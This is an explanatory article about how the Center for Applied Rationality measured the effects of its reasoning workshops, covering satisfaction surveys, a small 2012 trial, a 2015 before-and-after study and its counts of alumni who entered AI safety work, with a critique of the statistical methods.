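# How the Center for Applied Rationality measured its workshops, and what the evidence shows

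## What CFAR taught and what it wanted to measure

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a US nonprofit that runs short residential workshops on reasoning, planning and motivation. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Salamon came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had found that people struggled to think clearly about the dangers of advanced AI. She volunteered to work on that problem in 2011, according to Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The workshops grew out of that concern but covered thinking in general.

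Between 2012 and 2020 CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer. Attending a workshop cost $3,900. Around 25 participants lived on site with the instructors, took classes, practised in pairs and talked into the evening. Total attendance has been about 1,900, though CFAR notes that this counts some people more than once.

One of the classes teaches goal factoring, in which a person asks what each option is for and then looks for a plan that serves those purposes better. Most people weigh the options against each other instead. The handbook chapter on the technique, *Goal Factoring*, begins with someone choosing, after a hard week, between a friend's party and a night at home with leftovers and a film. An entry also called *Goal Factoring* on LessWrong, the online forum where much of CFAR's early audience gathered, has a neater example: someone who goes to the gym for exercise and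 browses Facebook for company could drop both and play tennis with a friend.

A trigger-action plan ties an intended action to a concrete cue, for example "when I sit down at my desk, I will write down the day's hardest task before I open my email". CFAR took the idea from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who studied it under the name "implementation intentions". Many studies have found that people make more progress towards a goal when someone tells them to form such a plan. CFAR's workshop aimed to teach people to form the plans unprompted and to keep doing so at home, which is harder. A CFAR researcher wrote in 2014 that he knew of no academic research on teaching this.

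Goal factoring had even less support. It comes from no particular body of psychological research, and the handbook labels its chapter "anecdotally strong". CFAR developed classes like this one by teaching a technique, hearing how people got on with it, revising it and teaching it again. One of Critch's early techniques worked for none of the first people he taught; after he and his colleagues changed their account of why it should work, more people could use it. This is a sensible way to improve a class, but it relies on what participants tell the instructor. CFAR also didn't offer a fixed procedure that an outsider could test. In *Participant Handbook*, Sabien (2021) warned newcomers that neither the book nor the workshop is a guide full of straightforward instructions for thinking better.

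### From "important problems" to AI risk

In a fundraising post of December 2013, CFAR described its long-term goal as creating people "who can and will solve important problems", whatever those problems turned out to be. It wanted a community with three properties. Competence meant getting things done by working hard, following through on plans, organising a team or running a business. Epistemic rationality meant forming accurate beliefs, especially when data are scarce or a person wants a particular answer to be true. "Do-gooding" meant wanting to improve the world and habitually starting or supporting projects that might do so.

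These need different measures. A questionnaire about productivity might detect a gain in competence, but it would not show whether a participant had become more productive in the service of a false belief. CFAR told donors it needed to run more formal experiments, and it listed the long-term effect of rationality training on "meaningful life outcomes" among its research aims for 2014. One commenter on the post thought the training was valuable at that stage mainly as research and development, and hoped for randomised trials that would test its effect on life outcomes or the accuracy of people's forecasts.

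In December 2016 Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR would now concentrate on AI safety. Among the people CFAR hoped to reach were students in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works even in a field as confusing as AI safety. CFAR was already interested in AI safety, and in July 2015 had run the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week training for prospective AI safety researchers. In a post for CFAR at the end of 2025, Salamon wrote that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. So the announcement probably changed CFAR's stated aim more than its sources of funding. It also lost CFAR some goodwill. One small donor objected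 that staff who worked and socialised mostly with people already convinced about AI risk would be tempted to favour whichever methods of reasoning supported that conclusion.

CFAR stopped its workshops in 2020 with the COVID-19 pandemic and went on what it called a sabbatical. It ran only four free workshops, in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, before announcing two pilots in September 2025. These took place in California that November and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. CFAR then scheduled another workshop for the end of September 2026. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) lists the next for March 2027, with goal factoring and trigger-action plans still on the timetable.

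About two thirds of the material comes from the old curriculum, but CFAR no longer designs its workshops to recruit people into AI safety. Salamon says openly that randomised trials have not verified most of what CFAR teaches. The 2025 announcement, which came after more than a decade of workshops, asked readers to suggest what data CFAR should collect to find out how participants are doing.

### Two separate questions

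In its 2017 impact report, CFAR judged its success by asking "What effect does CFAR have on people?" and what those people then do for the world, particularly on AI risk, that they would not have done without CFAR.

The answers can differ completely. Suppose that after a workshop, 25 people plan their weeks better and enjoy their jobs more, and all stay in those jobs. The workshop has done them good but has done next to nothing about AI risk. Now suppose that 24 of the 25 gain nothing, while the last, a mathematician unsure about taking a research post at MIRI, resolves those doubts and accepts. A survey of the whole group would show roughly no change, because one person's large change barely moves an average of 25, but a donor who cares about AI risk might think the money well spent. People argued this way at the time. On LessWrong, a defender of the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program called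 it a resounding success because it had led to hires at MIRI, and made no claim that the median participant had gained any skill.

A workshop could also change people a good deal and leave the world worse off, if it drew someone away from more useful work. Evidence that participants changed therefore cannot show whether CFAR reduced AI risk. A list of impressive alumni is a poor guide to what the next participant should expect.

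### Why satisfaction scores settle neither

Customer satisfaction ratings are the easiest data to collect, and CFAR's were very high. A few days after each workshop, it sent participants a survey with the question "0 to 10, are you glad you came?" The average answer was 9.3. In 2014 it asked the same question of 20 randomly chosen alumni who had attended 3 to 18 months earlier. Eighteen replied, and their average answer was 9.6.

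A CFAR researcher presented these figures on LessWrong in reply to someone who had called the classes a waste of time. He also pointed to detailed reviews on participants' blogs, including one by a man who had arrived thinking there was an even chance that the workshop made people feel they were improving but had no actual effect. He wrote that conversations and interviews with a broader set of alumni gave a similar picture. He conceded that CFAR had less data on its shorter events and that their benefits were probably modest.

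Other forum members were not persuaded. One wrote that people who pay a lot for something tend to convince themselves it was worth the price, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. The critic thought a fair test would be to charge a second group $3,900 for a workshop of impressive-sounding techniques known to be useless and then compare the two groups' scores, but admitted that running it would be unethical. CFAR's refund policy partly answered the objection, since participants who regretted the fee could ask for it back and so had less need to rationalise it.

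A critic who had attended a workshop, partly on the strength of those blog reviews, raised more specific points:

- The question leads the respondent, because "are you glad you came?" already suggests the answer. CFAR could as easily have asked how dissatisfied people were.
- CFAR had given the number of non-replies for its sample of 20, but not for the main feedback survey. If unhappy participants ignored that survey, 9.3 is too high by an unknown amount.
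- The reviewers all seemed to know LessWrong, CFAR or effective altruism before they went. People who disliked the workshop may simply have drifted out of the community, and so out of earshot.

Some of the evidence withstands these objections better than the rest. Random selection addresses the worry about friendly reviewers fairly well, at least among people who had already chosen to attend. Non-response hardly matters in the small survey, because the average would still have been about 8.6 if both missing alumni had answered zero. It seems safe to conclude that most participants were glad they went and were still glad months later.

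The score doesn't show why people were glad. They may have made friends or benefited from four days away from work, and a participant can be delighted with a technique they never use again. Scores this close to the top of the scale also make it hard to tell a good workshop from a better one.

An average can also hide rare bad experiences. When CFAR announced its return in 2025, Sabien, who had left its staff in 2019, publicly advised people not to go because he did not trust some of the team to take proper care of participants. He added that more than 95% of participants seemed unaffected by these problems. Salamon acknowledged the criticism in her year-end post for CFAR and said that a sizable majority of the people she had heard from welcomed the restart. The satisfaction scores could not be used to settle the disagreement, because if 24 people out of 25 answer 10 and the last answers 2,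 the average is still 9.7.

### What better evidence needs

The "glad you came" score is a self-report, meaning it relies on what people say about themselves. "I procrastinate less now" is also a self-report, whereas a record of how many deadlines a participant met would be an observation of behaviour. Self-reports have no obvious substitute for measuring something like life satisfaction, but flattery and wishful thinking can distort them. A workshop that teaches people to notice their own habits may also change how they describe themselves before it changes what they do.

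Even honest answers can mislead if they come from unusual people. A selection effect is a difference caused by who attends or who answers rather than by the workshop. People who spend $3,900 and four days on self-improvement are probably trying to change in other ways too, and their lives might have improved that year even without CFAR.

A related problem is regression to the mean. People surveyed at an unusually high or low point tend to be closer to their own average the next time. Someone who books a workshop during a very bad month will probably feel better a year later, even if the workshop had no effect.

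The usual remedy for both problems is a control group of comparable people who do not attend. If forty people applied for twenty places and CFAR drew lots, the twenty not chosen would show how much such people change in a year without a workshop. Drawing lots would give both groups the same mix of ambitious people and people at a low point, apart from chance differences. The critic who had attended a workshop suggested a cheap version in which volunteers would be randomly assigned to one of two one-day events.

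Researchers usually express the resulting change as an effect size, *d*, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores between people:

*d* = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

If participants' average rating of their satisfaction with work is 6.0 before a workshop and 6.7 a year later, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is 0.35. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare results from different scales, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

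*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, written by a participant in the Austin workshop, compares an effect of 0.36 on satisfaction with work or school, from CFAR's 2015 survey study, with a figure of about 0.3 for antidepressants. The participant found the comparison impressive. A commenter objected that drug trials measure the gain over a placebo group, whereas the CFAR study had no control group and may have recorded the progress of people who would have improved anyway. The participant agreed and proposed comparing people who attend CFAR workshops with people who attend other gatherings of the same community. That would be a demanding test because it would separate the value of the classes from the value of good company.

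All of this depends on the counterfactual, what a person would have done without CFAR. The Austin participant reported that conversations with instructors had saved at least 20 hours of research work, but admitted that the same advice was probably available elsewhere. A control group can provide an estimate of the counterfactual for a group of people, but not for a single career. If a doctoral student joins MIRI after a workshop, nobody can observe whether they would have joined six months later anyway, so someone has to ask the student or make a judgement. CFAR tried the group comparison first, in a small randomised trial in 2012, and turned to judgements about individual careers later.

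## Surveys before and after the workshop

### The 2012 trial

CFAR ran its first workshops in the summer of 2012 and used a lottery to assign places to some of its applicants. Fifteen got places and 17 became a control group. Both groups filled in a survey beforehand and another about a year later, and their friends filled in surveys about them. CFAR also interviewed people on intellectual topics and tried to score how well they reasoned, but the scores were unreliable and it didn't repeat the interviews.

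In a brief account to donors in December 2013, CFAR reported no visible rise in participants' income, happiness or exercise. Participants did improve on a two-question measure of emotional stability (p = .002) and on a short questionnaire (p = .007) about self-efficacy, the belief that one can solve most problems with enough effort. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the workshop had no effect.

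The disappointing results mean less than they seem to. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers usually want at least 80%. With groups of 15 and 17 and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly

*d* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/15 + 1/17) ≈ 0.99

where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. An exact calculation gives 1.03. An effect of that size would lift the average participant above about 85% of the control group. If the workshop had raised happiness by half a standard deviation, which would be a remarkable result for a few days' teaching, CFAR would have had little better than a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Adjusting for people's scores on the first survey would have helped, though probably not enough to reveal a modest effect. CFAR called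 the flat results "non-negligible evidence of absence", which is fair only for very large effects.

Small samples distort positive results too. In a simple comparison of 15 people with 17, a p-value of .007 requires an observed difference of about one standard deviation, so any effect that reaches that level will look large. A few years later, CFAR measured the same two traits in a larger group with longer questionnaires and found that self-efficacy rose by 0.16 and emotional stability by 0.13.

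One potential donor was pleased that CFAR had run a trial at all but disappointed that it seemed to ignore the negative results. The donor asked whether any result would make CFAR shut down. CFAR replied that it had asked few people many questions, knowing that most results would be negative and that anything near p = .05 would probably be a fluke. It wanted to learn which hypotheses to test more carefully later. CFAR left the question about shutting down for a Skype call.

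That is a sensible use of a pilot, but outsiders can't learn much from one that isn't published. The December 2013 post promised full details "soon", including many more negative results. Two years later, a member of the control group complained on LessWrong that CFAR still hadn't reported the data, and trusted its newer research less as a result. CFAR explained that it had thought the underpowered results uninformative, called the decision not to write them up a mistake, and again promised to do so. *On the cost effectiveness of ESPR*, Sempere's later evaluation of a European summer school where some CFAR instructors taught, described a small 2012 trial as "either unpublished or unfindable". CFAR doesn't appear to have published the full results since.

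### The 2015 study

For its next study, CFAR dropped the control group so that it could have a larger sample. CFAR researcher Dan Keys (2015) explained in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that another randomised trial would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year. He surveyed participants about a week before their workshop and again about a year after it. Among participants in workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, 196 completed the first survey, and 135 of them took the second. Their average age was about 27.

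Keys reported 24 measures, covering well-being, personality, behaviour and productivity. The table gives half of them, including all the largest gains.

| Measure | Effect size (*d*) | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Good habits when working on projects | 0.45 | p < .001 |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | p < .001 |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | p < .001 |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | p < .001 |
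| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | p < .01 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | p < .001 |
| Happiness | 0.19 | p < .01 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | p < .05 |
| Social support | 0.11 | not significant |
| Growth mindset | 0.07 | not significant |
| Income | 0.05 | not significant |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | not significant |

An effect of 0.36 would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. Before the workshop, participants said they found a new technique that helped them about once every 98 days, and a year later about once every 59 days. They tried a larger share of the techniques they heard about, and a larger share of those worked (39%, up from 31%), but they didn't hear about more techniques than before.

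Keys counted anything that resulted from attending as an effect of the workshop, including a new friendship or a changed self-image. This makes sense for a donor who wants to know whether workshops help people, but it means the gains can't be credited to goal factoring or any other particular class.

The measures that changed little were mostly the more factual ones. Income barely rose, even among people who weren't students, though a year is a short time to increase it. Participants didn't work more hours, and Keys doubted that longer hours would be an improvement. Social support, measured by how many people participants had recently spent time with, could confide in, or could stay with if they needed somewhere to sleep, showed no clear change. The one factual gain was in the share of people in a romantic relationship, which rose from 58% to 67%. Growth mindset, the belief that people can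 change in important ways, had little room to rise because the average was already about 3 on a scale of 1 to 4.

### The tests of reasoning

The survey relied on self-report except for four tests of reasoning errors, which came closest to measuring whether participants thought more accurately. In one test, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that they can't tell, but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George; if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her.

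A person who has seen this puzzle once may remember it, so Keys gave each test to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This avoided practice effects but greatly reduced statistical power. On the puzzle, 34% answered correctly before the workshop and 43% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .31). With about 60 people in each half, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the share answering correctly had risen to nearly 60%.

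The other three tests covered overconfidence, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate) and framing (answering differently when the question is worded differently). Keys couldn't find a statistically significant bias in the sample to begin with, so he was unlikely to be able to show that the workshop had reduced one. He said the study was underpowered for cognitive biases. CFAR therefore had no good evidence either way on whether the workshop helped people avoid these biases, the skill most closely tied to its name.

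### How many of the gains could be chance?

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved by a statistically significant amount. If nothing had really changed, about one of the 24 would pass a 5% threshold by chance, so chance can't plausibly explain the whole pattern. It could explain some of the weaker results, such as the gain in life satisfaction.

A strict way to guard against this is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .05 / 24, or about .002. Five results meet that threshold: project habits, emotions, work satisfaction, technique acquisition and conscientiousness. Happiness is just above it, at about .0023. The correction is probably too strict, because many of the measures overlap. But CFAR added or removed eight questions while the study was running, and Keys left those out of the results, so 24 slightly understates how many things CFAR tried to measure. A commenter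 on LessWrong recommended that CFAR publish its planned analyses in advance next time, which would settle such questions.

Two of the five surviving results, project habits and emotions, have the largest effects in the study, but Keys's caution applies to both. He thought the workshop probably taught people that planning for obstacles is a good idea and that it is desirable for emotions to help with one's goals. Participants might then give the approved answer without having changed their behaviour. Planning for obstacles was only one of four questions about project habits, but it showed the biggest gain. Two of the other three questions also improved significantly, so the project habits result is still some evidence of change. The results for work satisfaction, technique acquisition and conscientiousness are safer to rely on.

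### Desirable answers and the friends' surveys

Keys partly answered the general worry that people flatter themselves in surveys. The same people answered the same questions twice, so constant self-flattery would cancel out. They also had a motive to look good the first time, since they were describing themselves to the people about to teach them. This reply works only for people whose idea of a good answer the workshop didn't change. An untreated control group wouldn't fix the problem, because its members wouldn't have picked up CFAR's opinions about planning and emotions.

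Ratings by other people would help more, because those people wouldn't be grading themselves. CFAR sent surveys to two friends of each participant, before the workshop and about a year after, though the friends may have heard a good deal about the workshop. In December 2015 Keys was finishing the data collection and planned to post the results within a few weeks. CFAR doesn't appear to have published those results, or the friends' ratings from the 2012 trial. This is perhaps the most frustrating gap in the evidence, because CFAR had already done much of the work.

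### The people who didn't reply

Another worry is attrition, since 61 people never took the second survey. If they gained nothing, the true effects would be 69% of the reported ones, and the gain in work satisfaction would fall from 0.36 to about 0.25. Keys thought this assumption too pessimistic but acknowledged that it isn't the worst case, since some of the missing people may have got worse.

He checked in two ways whether missing replies had skewed the average gain, using a single combined score for each participant. First, he compared gains by the order in which people replied, assuming that those who needed several reminders resemble those who never answered. The quickest tenth gained far more than the rest (1.29, against roughly 0.43), but after that, gains barely varied with reply order. Extending this trend to the people who never replied lowered the average only from 0.54 to 0.51.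 Second, he kept contacting non-responders from the two most recent workshops until 42 of 48 people (88%) had replied. The average gain at those workshops was also 0.54.

The match is less precise than it looks, because an average from 42 people has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. Still, both checks suggest that attrition inflated the results only modestly. Keys handled attrition better than the other threats to the results.

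The figure of 0.54 is easy to misread because it is larger than any effect in the table. Keys built it from 12 variables chosen because they had shown significant gains, so a high average was guaranteed. He also used a different scale. Each effect in the table is the average change divided by the spread of people's scores before the workshop, whereas the combined score is the average change divided by the spread of the *changes*. People differ from one another in conscientiousness much more than they change in a year, so the second divisor is smaller. On that scale, the gain in conscientiousness would be about 0.39 instead of 0.24. Averaging 12 variables also reduces noise, which makes the divisor smaller still. The combined score is useful for comparing early repliers with late ones, but it is not a sound estimate of the size of CFAR's effect.

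### Would they have improved anyway?

Ordinary ageing can't explain much of the change. Keys cited research showing that happiness, life satisfaction, emotional stability and extraversion don't rise on average during people's twenties. Conscientiousness does rise, but by about 0.03 a year, compared with the 0.24 increase he found among participants. People who book a rationality workshop may already be improving faster than their peers, so he also checked whether older participants had scored higher than younger ones on the first survey. Overall, their scores were barely higher.

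The gap between the two surveys happened to range from 190 to 564 days because of scheduling, which gave him his best check on whether participants were improving for reasons unrelated to CFAR. If they were improving steadily for such reasons, those who waited 15 months should have gained much more than those who waited six. They hadn't, and the correlation between waiting time and gain was −0.05.

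If steady improvement explained the entire combined gain of 0.54, the correlation should have been about +0.16, just outside the margin of error around Keys's figure. If it explained half the gain, the correlation should have been about +0.08, well inside the margin. Steady improvement is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it could explain a fair part of it.

The check would not detect regression to the mean. People who signed up at a low point and recovered within a few months would look equally improved after six months and after fifteen, as they would if the workshop had given them a lasting boost.

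Keys had less evidence against a one-off rebound of this kind. Many participants sign up months ahead, so some of the recovery would happen before the first survey. He also asked five CFAR staff, without telling them why, to rate whether people tend to arrive at a low point (−10) or a high point (+10). They answered +3, −4, +3, −2 and +2, and all five stressed that they were guessing. From the average of 0.4, he concluded that the measured effects were probably about right or slightly too small, though he said he was very uncertain.

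Five guesses that disagree about the direction seem like weak evidence for that. The staff also met most participants for the first time at the workshop, so they had little idea of what was normal for them. The drop in people feeling that their lives were stuck is what one would expect from a helpful workshop, but also from a group that signed up because they felt stuck.

### The missing comparison group

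A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that CFAR could have made a comparison without random admission by following people who resembled its participants, such as those who wanted to come but had a scheduling conflict. Keys replied that selecting people that strictly would yield too few. CFAR had considered surveying LessWrong members, newsletter subscribers or rejected applicants, but had decided against it for this study. He asked whether the commenter would be much more confident in the results if one of those groups had shown little change. The commenter thought that people interested in CFAR would probably be a good enough comparison group, since they could be pursuing self-improvement elsewhere, but wouldn't commit to a view without seeing how similar the groups were at the start.

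The choice of comparison group matters a good deal. Surveying newsletter subscribers at a random moment would show how much such people change in a year, but it would reveal little about a rebound, because nothing special had prompted them to fill in the survey. Applicants who had to cancel would be much better, since they too had reached the point of wanting to go. CFAR had recruited a non-random comparison group from LessWrong in 2012, and those results were among the ones it had failed to publish.

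Sempere thought the 2015 study showed that there was probably some effect, but that its size "could be wildly overestimated". He accepted delaying a randomised trial, though not indefinitely, and suggested randomly assigning applicants to attend either this year or next. The problem Keys described would remain under this plan. Detecting an effect of 0.36 with 80% power would take about 120 people in each group, so CFAR would have needed about 120 applicants willing to wait a year. In 2013 it had told donors that demand wasn't yet reliable enough to run workshops as often as it wanted. A large trial would therefore have been hard, but a modest comparison group of would-be participants looks feasible. Even an imperfect one would have tested the rebound explanation better than the staff poll did.

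Without a control group, readers have to assume for themselves what would have happened otherwise. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* compared CFAR's 0.36 with the effect of antidepressants. Its author later explained that they had assumed satisfaction would stay roughly the same without some treatment or change in circumstances, and admitted that they hadn't read the research on whether it does.

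## CFAR's reports on alumni who entered AI safety

The before-and-after surveys measured the average participant, but donors worried about AI risk cared more about what a few alumni had gone on to do. In a grant proposal, *Metrics and Milestones*, CFAR promised to devise clear metrics within six months of receiving the money and publish them within a year. It would track, among other things, the changes of plan participants reported after a workshop. Without the grant, CFAR expected to reach only about 15% of its milestones in that time, because managers would be busy selling workshop places.

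### Case studies of successful alumni

The case studies in CFAR (2017), published that January, describe alumni whose work related to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), especially AI safety. CFAR chose these people because of what they were already doing, so their stories can't show how often a workshop leads to such work. The case studies are still useful because several of the alumni tried to guess what they would have done without CFAR.

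Patrick LaVictoire, a MIRI researcher, attended a workshop in 2012 while choosing between academia and data science. LaVictoire thought that CFAR's existence had raised the chance of ending up at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, but warned that this guess might not be well calibrated. If the guess is right, 60 of 100 people in LaVictoire's position would join MIRI with CFAR's influence and 30 would join without it, so CFAR would get credit for half of LaVictoire's hiring.

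Scott Garrabrant was a mathematics student who had already made progress on some of MIRI's research problems when he attended the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program. He had a year of his doctorate left and was deciding between MIRI and a postdoctoral job. After the programme he committed to MIRI and finished the doctorate in five months. He guessed that without CFAR he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc instead. Jessica Taylor, who had planned to work on machine learning at Google, thought she would probably have joined MIRI eventually, but gave a 10% to 50% chance that she never would have.

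Three MIRI researchers who had attended CFAR programmes estimated that CFAR contributed about half of one career, a smaller share of another, and six months of the third plus some chance of the rest. By these estimates, crediting CFAR with all three careers would overstate its contribution. The estimates could still be too high or too low, because all three researchers made them in hindsight, knowing how their decisions had turned out.

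CFAR's most striking case, that of Benya Fallenstein, has no such estimate. MIRI had discussed hiring Fallenstein, who was already collaborating on its research, but Fallenstein found leaving a PhD programme hard to face. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, Fallenstein talked to a CFAR staff member and used goal factoring and other techniques to work out what felt so bad about leaving. Fallenstein saw that the problems were fixable and made plans to join MIRI. Fallenstein later asked about Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015. Soares thought he would otherwise have taken at least a couple of years longer to get involved.

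If this account is right, one conversation had large effects. But it had them through several steps, and at each step something else might have produced the same result. MIRI wanted to hire Fallenstein and might have found another way to settle those doubts. The same problem affects the case study of the Future of Life Institute, a research and outreach organisation that four CFAR alumni helped to found. The case study traces part of CFAR's contribution from its workshops to Boston's rationality community, then to a shared house where some of the community's members lived, and finally to the volunteers who helped launch the institute.

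Soares also answered an objection to most claims about recruitment, that an organisation which loses one candidate can hire another. He thought MIRI was so short of suitable researchers between 2013 and 2016 that a missing recruit would usually have meant a smaller team. If so, each hire mattered more to MIRI, but it is still unclear how much the world gained, because Taylor, for one, had hoped that working at Google would also have some effect on AI safety.

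### Counting increases in expected impact

To get beyond hand-picked examples, CFAR surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and again, with more prompts for written answers, in June 2017. It asked whether their positive impact on the world had grown because of CFAR and, if so, what they were doing differently and how CFAR had contributed. Staff then read each person's answers and decided whether three things seemed true:

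1. The person's current path was high-impact.
2. It was substantially better than their old path.
3. CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

CFAR counted anyone who met all three criteria as having an "increase in expected impact", or IEI. A path could qualify based on its future promise if the person was taking concrete steps along it.

For donors, the threshold was giving $5,000 to effective charities or planning to give 5% of their income. Suppose an alum who used to give $3,000 now gives $10,000, and would probably be giving $4,000 without CFAR. The current gift is above $5,000, the increase is $7,000, and CFAR's apparent contribution is $6,000, so this person has an IEI. If they would have been giving $8,000 anyway, CFAR's apparent contribution is only $2,000 and they fail the third test.

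CFAR had 894 alumni in June 2017 and identified 159 IEIs, or 18%. Staff sorted them by main type of work.

| Main type of work | Alumni with an IEI |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| Technical AI safety path, with no job or track record yet | 28 |
| Other effective altruism career path | 27 |
| Other effective altruism or AI organisations | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| MIRI, as staff or collaborators | 15 |
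| CFAR and its sister programmes for students | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

The figure of 159 is not a count of people CFAR moved into AI safety, which the table doesn't give. The 28 people on a technical safety path had, by definition, not yet found a job in the field. The 15 at MIRI include people who only collaborated with it. The 19 at other organisations include staff of the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI as well as staff of GiveWell, which recommends charities. Both groups include people who had since left. A MIRI researcher with an IEI may not have changed career, since someone who joined sooner than they otherwise would have could also qualify. Counting the 13 who worked with CFAR or its sister programmes is slightly circular, because their work counts as impact only if CFAR's programmes are valuable.

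The 18% figure also in effect assumes that almost none of the alumni who didn't fill in the survey, roughly half of the total, had an IEI. Among the 450 or so who did respond, the rate was about 36%. If nonrespondents had benefited just as often, around 320 alumni would have had an IEI. The true number is probably between CFAR's count and 320, because people whose lives CFAR had changed had more reason to answer. CFAR also recorded "no IEI" for about a quarter of respondents because they had written too little for staff to judge.

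CFAR's figure is conservative in its treatment of non-response. The real effect could still be smaller than 18%, because CFAR largely took the alumni's explanations, and its staff's reading of them, on trust.

### What the interviews added

In July 2017 CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews. It focused on people whose work was relevant to existential risk and whose paths CFAR had plausibly affected, and left out those whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. Two didn't reply or didn't want a profile. CFAR dropped another five because it didn't seem to have affected their paths much, which left 22.

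CFAR had picked people for whom its influence seemed plausible, but a closer look found little influence on 5 of the remaining 27. At the same rate, the full count of 159 IEIs would fall by about 30. The two groups aren't closely comparable, so this is only a rough indication, but it suggests that interviews would have ruled out some of the survey results.

Twelve of the 22 alumni CFAR was proudest of worked on AI safety, nine of them in technical roles. All 12 had known about the subject before they attended CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. CFAR had also identified most of the 22 as especially promising when they first arrived. The workshops therefore seem to have helped people who were already interested in AI safety decide to work on it, or start sooner.

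The alumni's own explanations fit this. Some said they had become more willing to consider unusual options, such as graduating early. Others found it easier to take existential risk seriously without feeling overwhelmed, or found a job through someone they had met at a workshop. Among the published case studies, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind's safety team comes closest to a conversion. CFAR said she had not given much thought to AI safety before attending a forerunner of its workshops in 2011. Even in her case, much of the persuasion happened afterwards, in conversations with Boston's rationality community.

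CFAR judged that 13 of the 22 alumni it profiled had gained at least as much impact as an effective altruism organisation gets from a new hire. Twelve of the 22 profiles were based mainly on work the alumni were expected to do in the future.

### Did the AI programmes work better?

CFAR also scored the size of each IEI from 0.1 to 10. By this measure, participants in its special AI programmes, such as the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, gained about 3.3 times as much impact as participants in ordinary workshops. This figure is the average of two estimates, 3.7 if every programme a person attended gets full credit for that person's IEI, and 2.9 if the first programme gets all the credit.

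Neither method accounts for selection. A programme for prospective AI safety researchers admits people who are already likely to enter that career. Even if it taught them nothing, more of them would take safety jobs than people from an ordinary workshop, and some would sincerely give the programme part of the credit. The scoring would then widen the gap between the two groups, because staff gave their highest average scores to people working at MIRI and at other effective altruism and AI organisations.

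CFAR's data suggest that this effect is large. Among alumni already involved in effective altruism or the rationality community before their first workshop, 32% had an IEI, 2.3 times the 14% rate among the others. CFAR acknowledged that factors that predict an IEI don't necessarily cause one. It could have run a better test by following up the applicants it had narrowly turned down for the AI programmes.

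The AI programmes may well have been more effective too. For four of the nine technical safety researchers among the 22, a special AI programme was the most influential part of their involvement with CFAR, although only about one in nine CFAR programmes focused on AI. But one would also expect such researchers to attend an AI programme.

### A few people matter most

CFAR studied individuals because it thought the impact of its alumni differed by more than a factor of 100, for example between someone who founds and runs a charity and someone who gives that charity $5,000. If so, averages are not very informative, and a control group of ordinary size would probably include none of the people with the most impact.

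The same unevenness makes the total extremely hard to estimate. Suppose staff score 158 alumni at 1 each and one more at 10, for a total of 168. If they then decide that the last person deserves 200, the total rises to 358, and CFAR's apparent impact more than doubles because of one judgement about one person. CFAR recognised the problem and said that it couldn't easily tell whether someone should score 10, 80 or 200. Its scores stopped at 10, which kept the totals stable but hid the differences that had motivated the exercise.

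For each profile, CFAR staff considered the size of the person's impact separately from CFAR's share of the credit. They asked how replaceable the person was, how large a donation the person's employer would accept to lose them, and what percentage of the increase in the person's impact CFAR was responsible for. Staff were less sure about the size of people's impact than about CFAR's role in it.

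### Who was judging, and what they could miss

This evidence depends almost entirely on people's memories of why they changed course. CFAR tried to counter politeness in the interviews by asking what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. People who wanted to sound positive could say they would be doing valuable things anyway, so they were no longer pushed towards praising CFAR. Interviewers also asked what else had influenced them, and asked for specific conversations or times they had used a technique.

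This question improves on "are you glad you came?", but only the interviewees were asked it. The count of 159 came mostly from a survey that asked alumni directly whether CFAR had increased their impact. People also can't answer the question accurately if they don't know how CFAR affected them. Ben Hoffman, a writer on effective altruism, attributed about 20% of the changes in his thinking directly to CFAR and another 40% to the wider rationality community, and said the two were hard to separate.

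CFAR staff decided what counted as high-impact, whether CFAR had played a significant role, and which profiles to keep. They had an incentive to make CFAR look effective, even if they tried to be fair. CFAR didn't report how often two staff members agreed, or whether anyone outside CFAR had checked a sample. Readers couldn't check the 22 profiles either, because CFAR kept them private on the grounds that they contained personal details and frank assessments of the kind a hiring committee makes. It was reasonable not to publish them, but an outsider could have read them in confidence.

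A more serious gap is that the method could not count harm. Someone who left useful work for something worse because of CFAR would count as having no IEI, the same as someone CFAR hadn't affected. CFAR acknowledged this limitation and noted that such people would tend to be missing from its interviews. It also said it might have missed benefits, such as changes in the wider community that helped people who had never attended, but nobody knows which omission is larger.

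### The argument over a standard metric

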